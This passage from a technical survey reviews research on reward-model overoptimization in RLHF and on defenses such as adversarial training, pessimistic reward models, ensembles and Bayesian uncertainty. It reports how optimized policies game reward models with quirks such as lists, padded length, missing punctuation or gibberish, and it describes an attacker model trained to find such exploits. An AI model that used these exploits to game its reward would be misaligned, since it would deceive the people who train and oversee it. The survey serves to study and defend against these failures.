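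The tests covered seven tasks, including superconductors with 86 design variables, two robot bodies, a robot controller with 5,126 weights, a fluorescent protein and two kinds of DNA sequence. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one. Conservative models averaged 0.985 across the tasks on a normalized scale, compared with 0.750 for a single ordinary model and 0.852 for the average of several. In three of the tasks, though, the "true" value came from another learned model.

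That measure favors someone who can test all 128 designs. For the median design, the conservative method had a smaller lead over the next best method, scoring 0.590 against 0.574. On the controller task, its median design scored 0.375, while the best controller in the data scored 1.0. The median also fell short of the best known design for the superconductors and one of the robot bodies, so someone who had to build an untested proposal would often have done better to reuse a known design.

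The true value of the designs also stayed high for longer when the search used a conservative model. With an ordinary model, gradient ascent found good designs after the right number of steps, but further steps made them worse, much as gold reward falls under overoptimization. This matters because developers can't tell when to stop the search without new measurements.

### Training a policy to attack a reward model

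Text comes in whole words, so a search can't move an answer smoothly along the gradient of its score. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, instead trained a language model to produce the adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), they reward this attacker for answers that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second reward model R₂ scores poorly:

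R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Any answer that scores below T(x) gets a lower reward than every answer that scores above it. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, which pushes the attacker toward answers that R₂ scores very low.

The first test used reward models with 8 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion. An attack counted as successful if the target rated the answer above average while the gold model rated it about two standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on every test prompt. Optimizing a policy against the target for three times as long as was useful succeeded on about 1% of them. The policy's answers were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The attack's success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when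 its objective gave the two reward models equal weight, and to zero when the objective had no threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the attacker's answer and the judge preferred the other one.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
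| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 | Has no punctuation |

Even the largest of these models gave high scores to answers that people could easily see were worse. The attacks transferred weakly, if at all, between reward models, which suggests that each model had its own errors.

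To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an above-average ordinary answer and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the attack on it. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

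Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the experiment with a gold model, the peak reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the reward declined much less afterward. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. A method that adds comparisons with random answers to other prompts needed less computing and was also competitive, though training with it was less stable.

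### Penalizing the winners of best-of-n

Xu and colleagues apply a penalty like Trabucco's to reward models in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). They start with an ordinary reward model r and fine-tune it to reduce

average r of best-of-n answers − average r of reference answers + w · (error on human comparisons)

The best-of-n answers are the ones that r picks. Training lowers their scores relative to ordinary answers, while the last term, with weight w, requires r to keep predicting people's choices. No one labels the best-of-n answers as bad. If the comparisons support a high score for one of them, lowering that score increases the error.

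This kind of training usually requires a second model that learns to exploit the reward model as it changes, which can be unstable. Best-of-n doesn't need a second model. Of all the ways to choose one of n answers by a score, choosing by r gives the highest average r, so the developers can find the strongest opponent of this kind by drawing n answers and taking the one with the highest r.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter reward model with n = 64 and used it to train a summarizer of the same size. The table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter model preferred the summarizer's output to summaries written by people, with the KL divergence in parentheses.

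| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one didn't. The pessimistic model's best result was almost the same as the ordinary model's result with the penalty. In separate best-of-n tests, the pessimistic model's win rate varied between 36.6% and 39.2% with no steady trend as n increased, so a difference of 0.6 points means little. The gain was clearer for movie reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0. The model that judged the movie review results had also labeled the training data.

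The policy that did well without a penalty also reached a KL divergence of 114 nats, while the best-of-64 search used in training can reach at most 3.2. Xu and colleagues' theorem is about best-of-n, so it doesn't cover this policy. It guarantees that best-of-n on the pessimistic reward will do almost as well as best-of-n on any other reward in the class, provided that the human comparisons cover the answers the other reward would select. The possible shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true reward (realizability). The result at 114 nats is encouraging, but it comes from small models and a single summarization task.

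### Strange labels and remaining errors

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues raised two objections to training on adversarial examples. People may find such strange cases hard to label, and a network may still have other adversarial examples after training on many correctly labeled ones.

The later methods mostly avoid asking people. Bukharin and colleagues' rule marks every successful attack as the worse answer, but human judges agreed for only 79% of the attacks on the largest reward model. In some pairs, the two answers may have been about equally good. A model is not always a better judge. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest the attacks may fool model judges too. The judge and the target are also both Llama models, so they may share some errors.

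People could easily label repeated prompts and missing punctuation. The objection is more serious for answers whose faults people can't see, such as a false claim that a program passed its tests. Treating everything the search finds as bad would catch these answers but also reject good ones. Some of the images Nguyen and colleagues evolved, for example, did look like a bagel or a strawberry once people knew the category, and a selective art competition accepted a set of the evolved images.

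At its limit, such a rule would make a critic reject anything it can distinguish from the original examples. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system might then fail to make an acceptable screwdriver just because it lacked the exact shade of paint. Xu and colleagues limit this effect by also requiring the reward model to fit the human comparisons. Trabucco and colleagues limit it by reducing the penalty once the average prediction at the endpoints exceeds the average for known designs by no more than a set amount.

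The evidence on the second objection is mixed. Fifteen rounds of retraining didn't protect the digit network, one round helped the photograph network, and two rounds stopped the attack on reward models. But the last result shows only that one kind of search failed, and a search designed to get around the defense might still succeed. Labels can never cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible errors. Even if every pixel were pure black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible digit images, and the 15 rounds labeled 20,000. Retraining therefore works only if the network learns something general from the labeled errors, and the photograph network partly learned the wrong thing.

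A search can also miss errors because of how it chooses its targets. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may overlook a bad answer that both reward models rate highly. Such shared errors can be common. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one digit-recognition network, a second network that differed only in its random starting weights gave 27% of them the same label with at least 99% confidence.

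## Using disagreement among several reward models

To build an ensemble, developers train several reward models for the same job and score each answer with all of them. They treat scores that agree as well founded, and take disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, in which case they can lower the answer's score. The method helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues' two digit-recognition networks shared some mistakes but not all.

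### How the members come to differ

Many settings of a reward model's weights fit the same preference data about equally well, and randomness in training determines which one the model ends up with. Two models trained on the same data can therefore give similar scores to familiar answers but different scores to unfamiliar ones.

Developers can make the reward models in an ensemble differ in several ways. They can give each model different random starting weights in its head, the new last layer that outputs the score. They can also shuffle the comparisons into a different order for each model or give each a different subset. Alternatively, they can have the models share one large network and train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each. The most expensive option is to pretrain a separate language model for each reward model, with different starting weights and a different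 sample of text.

All but the last of these usually start from a single pretrained network, so their members inherit the same representations of text. If length is a prominent feature in that network, all the members will easily learn to reward it.

Averaging the members' scores cancels part of the error that differs between them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much remains when the errors are correlated. For J members whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

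J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members with independent errors. If ρ is 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2.

In the earlier example, quality and error have the same spread, and a search picks the highest scorer among 1,000 answers. With a single reward model, the winner's average quality is 2.3. Five models with independent errors would raise it to 3.0. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would raise it only to 2.6, and any number of further models would add less than 0.1.

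### A weak signal of error

An early test on language models gave a negative result. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. Each member had its own randomly initialized head and trained on its own random half of the comparisons, but all started from the same pretrained model.

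Gleave and Irving first used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. If the reward models disagree about a pair because they have had too little relevant training data, a label for that pair should improve them more than a label for a random one. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 pairs and picked the one with the most disagreement, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

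This could have had several causes, so they also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. Training the members on different subsets of the data made no significant difference.

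The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But the ensemble was poor at identifying which of its predictions were wrong for lack of data.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model caused the problem. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has learned, but this also keeps the ensemble members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead. They noted that an earlier study had used disagreement to choose comparisons in simulated robotics and Atari games and had found a benefit in about three quarters of the tasks. Their own test covered only summarization and used existing summaries, whereas the errors that matter for overoptimization are in answers that a search has selected for their high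 scores.

### Large gains against a gold model

Coste and colleagues optimized against ensembles of five reward models and measured the quality of the result. The members differed only in the random initialization of their heads and the order of the data. They all trained on the full dataset because training on less would have made each one worse. Each member had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training pairs. To imitate disagreement among human raters, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

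Coste and colleagues tried the plain average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using best-of-n with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels, although the paper's abstract gives 70% for noisy labels. When the labels were noisy, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic scores didn't.

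In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty prevented it without notably reducing performance. A weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With clean labels, training the policy on the plain average almost tripled the variance among the members' scores. With noisy labels, the variance grew by about 2.5 times under the plain average but by only about 20% under the penalty. So optimizing the plain average moved the policy toward answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. Disagreement can help identify some of the extreme answers that a search selects, even when it is a poor guide to error on ordinary pairs.

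Small ensembles were enough for these gains. In most cases, four reward models did about as well as five, though three did noticeably worse. The pessimistic scores also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

### Varying the pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's explanation. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with a source text.

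The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they agreed with the human labels on an average of 71.4% of the Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. When a model picked the best of n answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did, and this gap also appeared in larger models. Models from the same run shared many of the errors that had made the answer win.

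Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble's average score to choose Reddit summaries by best-of-n. A larger reward model scored the chosen summaries higher than summaries from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles that varied the fine-tuning seed, and 90% for ensembles that varied the pretraining seed. Compared with single reward models, varying the fine-tuning seed therefore reduced losses in these comparisons by about a seventh, and varying the pretraining seed reduced them by about a third.

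In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score eventually fell for many of the single models and fine-tuning ensembles. For pretraining ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest size. But the larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the members, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those comparisons, as an evaluator and found more overoptimization.

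### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific changes in the optimized policies. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were formatted as lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single ensemble member raised the share as high for three of the five members.

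The Reddit summaries doubled in length and, by one measure, copied twice as much text from the original posts. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and optimization exaggerated both preferences. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source, and every ensemble member rewarded such summaries. Ensembles gave only small gains on that task, and whether the members shared a pretrained model made little difference.

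The members agreed about these answers, so a penalty for disagreement could do little to discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Suppose that longer answers did slightly better in the training data, and that the five reward models in an ensemble learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra paragraph. One extra paragraph then earns an average bonus of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Ten extra paragraphs multiply both figures by ten, to 10 points and 1.4. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 8.6 points, so the policy gains by making its answers longer. The penalty would have to exceed seven standard deviations to remove that gain.

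Now suppose the data contain no evidence about some other feature, and the five members' bonuses for it range from −0.2 to 0.2. As the policy uses the feature more, the average bonus stays at zero but the disagreement grows, so even a small penalty on disagreement discourages that use. An ensemble gives good protection when its members differ on whether to reward a feature at all, but little when they agree on the direction and differ only on the amount.

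Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit. Let each member's error be the sum of a part c that all the members share and an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance among the members' scores. The shared part appears only in the first formula, so an ensemble can have low disagreement and a large error.

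Analyzing the scores cannot recover the part of the error that all members share. If every member overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were 2 points better and the members rated them correctly. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

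Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and, when combined with a small KL penalty, can prevent it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. Both found that ensembles do better than single models, so they disagree only about how much overoptimization remains. No experiment has isolated the cause of this disagreement, but the studies differ in three ways that could explain it.

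The two studies used labels from different sources. Coste and colleagues took theirs from a gold model and added noise by reversing some at random. Random reversals don't consistently favor any feature, so they are less likely to push every member toward the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the dialogues and the Reddit summaries, and people can have consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer text.

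The choice of evaluator also affects which errors an experiment can detect. In the experiments with a gold model, that model's score defines quality. If the gold model overrates long answers and the ensemble learns to do the same, the measured reward goes up. Eisenstein and colleagues directly measured answer length and the use of lists and numbers, which revealed changes that an average score can hide. Their results with PaLM 2 suggest that an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble members can miss some of the errors.

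The studies also differed in how long they trained their policies. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps in most experiments and recorded the KL divergence and reward along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight of the KL penalty, roughly until the policy stopped improving. They argue that a policy measured partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at that KL divergence. A policy trained for longer may also find errors in the reward model that a shorter run would miss.

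### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computing of one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three designs in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. In the table, k is the number of ensemble members, M is the number of weights in the main network, L the number in a head and A the number in an adapter. The last column assumes each adapter has 1% as many weights as the main network.

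| Design | Weights | Three members, 7-billion-parameter network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | 21 billion |
| One network with several heads | M + kL | 7 billion |
| One network with several heads and adapters | M + kL + kA | 7.2 billion |

Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models with a 7-billion-parameter policy and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. In best-of-n with n up to 200, adapters did as well as separate models, and both did better than heads alone. Three separate models didn't fit in memory for reinforcement learning, where adapters did best among the remaining methods. On a set of two-turn conversations, adapters scored 4.35 and heads alone scored 4.20, but the margins of error were about 0.1 each. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave about the same results as plain averaging.

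Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, had more success with heads alone. They put three heads on one network of 1.3 billion parameters and trained a policy of the same size on the lowest of the three scores. A gold model with 6.7 billion parameters scored this policy about as high as one trained on three separate models, and the policy avoided the decline that a single reward model caused. Sharing a network means an ensemble needs much less compute, but the similar scores also suggest that the three separate models, which started from the same network, had little useful diversity.

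Adapters can also turn out too similar. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adapters with different random starting weights gave poor estimates of uncertainty. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters' weights. To compute it, they stack the adapters' weight matrices into one matrix and divide the sum of its singular values by its Frobenius norm, a measure of its overall size. For two adapters that each have a single row of weights, with both rows the same length, the result is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

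Zhai and colleagues report that this improved the uncertainty estimates and that a penalty based on them reduced overoptimization, as measured by gold models. The term makes the adapters' weights differ, but the adapters can still make the same mistakes because they all use features from one pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons.

WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one. Scoring an answer then takes no more compute than with one ordinary reward model. If the models have similar weights, the averaged model's score is close to the average of their scores. But with only one score, developers can't see where the models disagree. Averaging weights also generally requires models that started from the same pretrained network, since the same position in two separately pretrained networks can have unrelated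 functions. This generally rules out using separately pretrained models, the source of variation that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) create the variation inside one reward model. They copy parts of the network into eight "experts", one that processes every word and seven that are used selectively. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into an ordinary network by averaging their weights. In tests with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles of four separate models when four or six of the selective experts were active at a time.

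The gold score still fell after its peak, though it stayed well above the score for an ordinary reward model. The result also depended on the always-active expert's weight in the merger. At 10%, the proxy reward kept rising late in training while the gold reward fell. Fu and Xue's gold model was larger, with 13 billion parameters, but it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The gold score may therefore not have reflected errors that come from those data.

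### Newer evidence on shared errors

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when several language models jointly evaluated a policy's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly. The problems have known answers, so a faulty gold model can't explain the drop in accuracy.

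*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces overoptimization. But averaging can remove only the errors that differ between runs. If the training process tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, the average of a thousand such models will overrate them too.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports much larger gains outside language. The method discounts rewards when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when annotators do, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robotics. It assumes that the expected reward error never exceeds some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. A large error shared by all the ensemble members and annotators would break that assumption.

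Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit of ensembles on GSM8K with five judges from three model families. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and the judges' scores determined which one to keep. Compared with the average single judge, the five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the winner's score overstated its quality by less. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. None of the other methods, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, was reliably better at finding correct answers. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a single try, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

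In a separate experiment, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low because they measured each judge's error against the score of another learned judge, and a mistake by that outside judge looks like an error that all four panel members share.

None of these newer results shows that building or combining members differently removes the errors they share. Varying the pretraining seed has the best evidence of reducing those errors, but the lists and the long summaries remained.

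Shared errors are hard to measure accurately. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the judges with two outside measures of quality whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. Errors that appear relative to both measures then belong to the ensemble. GSM8K has an exact checker, but open-ended questions don't. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families on open-ended prompts, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of −0.21.

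## Keeping a probability distribution over the reward

An ensemble contains a handful of reward functions that fit the data. Bayesian methods consider every reward function in some class. They start with a prior over those functions and apply Bayes' rule:

P(reward | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | reward) · P(reward)

Updating a prior over reward functions on evidence gives a posterior. The evidence can be a reward function that a designer wrote or comparisons from raters. Where the evidence gives little information about part of the reward, the posterior stays about as wide as the prior. Its width measures epistemic uncertainty.

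### A written reward as evidence of the intended one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass and wants it to stay on the dirt, so she writes a reward with weights for dirt and grass. If the robot then reaches a field of lava, which Alice never considered, it may drive through it if it optimizes her reward as written.

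Their proposal is to treat the written reward as an observation. Alice chose it because it produced good behavior in the setting she had in mind, so it tells the robot what she wants only in that setting. Let a path ξ have the value wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists features such as the number of grass cells crossed and w holds their weights. If the true weights are w\*, the probability that Alice writes the weights w̃ for a training environment M is

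P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of a robot that follows w̃ in M, and β sets how reliably Alice picks a reward that works well.

Suppose Alice can choose between two rewards. In the training environment, the first leads the robot across 2 cells of grass and the second across 8, and she picks the first. With β = 1, she would do so 95% of the time if each cell of grass were truly worth −0.5, and 5% of the time if it were worth +0.5. If the robot began by considering these two values equally likely, it is now 95% sure that grass is bad. Neither path crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect either probability, and the robot's posterior for lava is the same as its prior.

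The full calculation sums over every reward that Alice could have written, and each term requires planning a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a random sample of rewards. Alternatively, they treat Alice's reward as if she had given β demonstrations of the behavior it produces in training, and infer which rewards would explain those demonstrations.

### Planning around the lava

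Maximizing expected reward under the posterior can still lead the robot into the lava, because it is the same as maximizing the reward with the average weights. If the average weight for lava is zero, the robot treats lava as harmless. To avoid this, the robot draws several samples of the weights from the posterior, scores each step of a path by the lowest reward any sample gives it, and picks the path with the highest total.

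This rule depends on where the reward's zero is set. If the designer gives one action all-zero features, its reward is zero under any weights. The robot will then choose that action unless the alternative has a positive reward under every sampled set of weights. Giving the alternative all-zero features instead would make it the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and measuring features relative to their training average worked best. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

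They tested the method on grid maps by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. When the features included an indicator for each terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the Bayesian robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

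In a harder version without the indicators, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When Alice fitted a linear reward directly to those numbers, the method still avoided lava. When she first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target and then assigned rewards to its output, every method did much worse. The classifier has to put lava into one of its three categories, and on a map with several lava cells it is fairly likely to label at least one of them a target.

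The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest it ask the designer about them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards as independent evidence. One environment with lava could then narrow the range of lava weights. But if the designer has the same blind spot in every environment, the errors aren't independent.

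A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that the set of possible true rewards has a prior and a workable way to approximate the posterior. The choice of set still matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward (a failure of realizability), for instance if the robot describes terrain only by its color. In a simpler case, the only feature is brightness, which is 1 for grass, 2 for dirt and 3 for lava. Alice's preference for dirt over grass implies a positive weight on brightness. But lava scores higher than dirt under every positive weight, so even a plan chosen for its worst-case reward leads into the lava.

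### A Gaussian around the trained weights

For a language reward model, the evidence is a set of comparisons. The last step of scoring is a weighted sum

r = θᵀz

where z is the vector of features that the network computes for a prompt and answer, and θ holds the weights of the head. The usual prior makes the weights independent and normally distributed around zero, each with variance 1/λ.

The exact posterior has no simple formula, so developers use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable weights and fit a parabola to the logarithm of the posterior at that peak. A distribution whose logarithm is a parabola is a Gaussian, and the sharper the peak, the smaller its variance. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the covariance C of the weights satisfies

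C⁻¹ = λI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d is the difference between the features of the two answers and p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The variance of a score then follows from the rule for the variance of a sum:

Var(r) = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ · Cov(θᵢ, θⱼ) · zⱼ = zᵀCz

Take two features whose weights have prior variance 1. Precision is the inverse of variance, and the precision of the data adds to that of the prior. If the data contribute a precision of 100 for the first weight and 0 for the second, the posterior variances are

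1/(1 + 100) ≈ 0.01 and 1/(1 + 0) = 1

The score has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for an answer with one unit of the first feature and 1 for an answer with one unit of the second, so a penalty on uncertainty would fall mostly on the second answer. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, a precision of 100 for the first feature takes at least 400 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of it. Comparisons between answers with the same amount of the second feature add nothing to the precision for the second feature.

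The variance leaves out the risk from any property that no feature represents, such as whether a programmer really ran the tests that an answer reports as passed. Two answers that differ only in this property have the same z, so they get the same score and the same variance, about 0.01 if each has one unit of the first feature and none of the second. If the property were a third feature with no data, an answer that also had one unit of it would have a variance of 1.01.

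More data can also make a misspecified model more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose quality rises by one point per paragraph up to three paragraphs and then falls, but no training answer is longer than three. A linear head learns a bonus of one point per paragraph. If the data precision for its weight is 10,000, an answer with 30 paragraphs gets a bonus of 30 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. Further comparisons of short answers would shrink the standard deviation without correcting the bonus.

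### Best-of-n and PPO with posterior uncertainty

The Laplace approximation can also cover adapter weights inside the network. The method treats the score as linear in those weights near their trained values, so the gradient of the score with respect to them replaces z in the variance formula. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) did this for a 70-million-parameter reward model, using pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which allows best-of-n up to about 8.4 nats.

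With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually declined as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance improved the gold score considerably. The penalty grew with n, as expected if the search was reaching unfamiliar answers. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member helped further. Yang and colleagues plot these gains but don't summarize their size. They also say in their conclusion that the method gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

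Their formula for the combined method assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it understates the variance when the members share errors.

The reinforcement learning evidence comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They use only the last layer's features and define the uncertainty of a score as

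U = b · √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M = λI + sum over training answers of z zᵀ

Developers can compute M⁻¹ once for an existing reward model, so scoring each new answer takes little more compute than usual. The paper proves that, with a chosen probability, the error in the reward is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so it doesn't strictly apply to a real one.

M adds up the features of individual answers, while the Laplace formula uses the differences within pairs. Suppose both answers in each of 200 comparisons have one unit of the second feature, and this feature is uncorrelated with the first. With λ = 1, M gives the second feature a precision of 401, although nothing can be learned about its weight from these comparisons. The Laplace precision would stay at 1. U is therefore closer to measuring how familiar an answer is than how much can be learned about its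 quality from the labels.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a reward model of the same size and scored samples every ten steps with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, the uncertainty estimate U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, slightly larger in total than the single reward model, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five such models didn't fix this.

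They then trained reward models on human preferences and subtracted a penalty based on U from each answer's score during PPO. The table shows how often the resulting policy's answers won and lost, as judged by GPT-4 and human labelers. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
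| PPO with the three-model ensemble | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |

The advantage over ordinary PPO was modest for dialogue and larger for summaries. The comparison with the ensemble is harder to interpret, because a 7-billion-parameter model may give better scores than three smaller ones regardless of how good their uncertainty estimates are. The main text plots how far the policies moved in the gold-model tests but gives no final KL divergence, so these runs can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' 8.4 nats.

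*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposed a reward model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations, so its uncertainty reflects the preferences in those demonstrations.

### Which estimates are accurate and calibrated

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty on the same data. The first is a linear head with a Laplace posterior, and the second is an ensemble of 20 small networks that take the features of a single frozen model as input. The other two change the model itself. One is an ensemble of eight adapters, and the other is a model fine-tuned with dropout, which scores each answer 20 times with a random part of its features switched off each time. The base models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

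Each method gives an answer a score and an interval around that score. A preference counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. The comparison also measures calibration using the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by probability and averages the gaps between predicted and actual frequencies. A separate measure counts only how far the actual frequency falls outside the predicted bounds.

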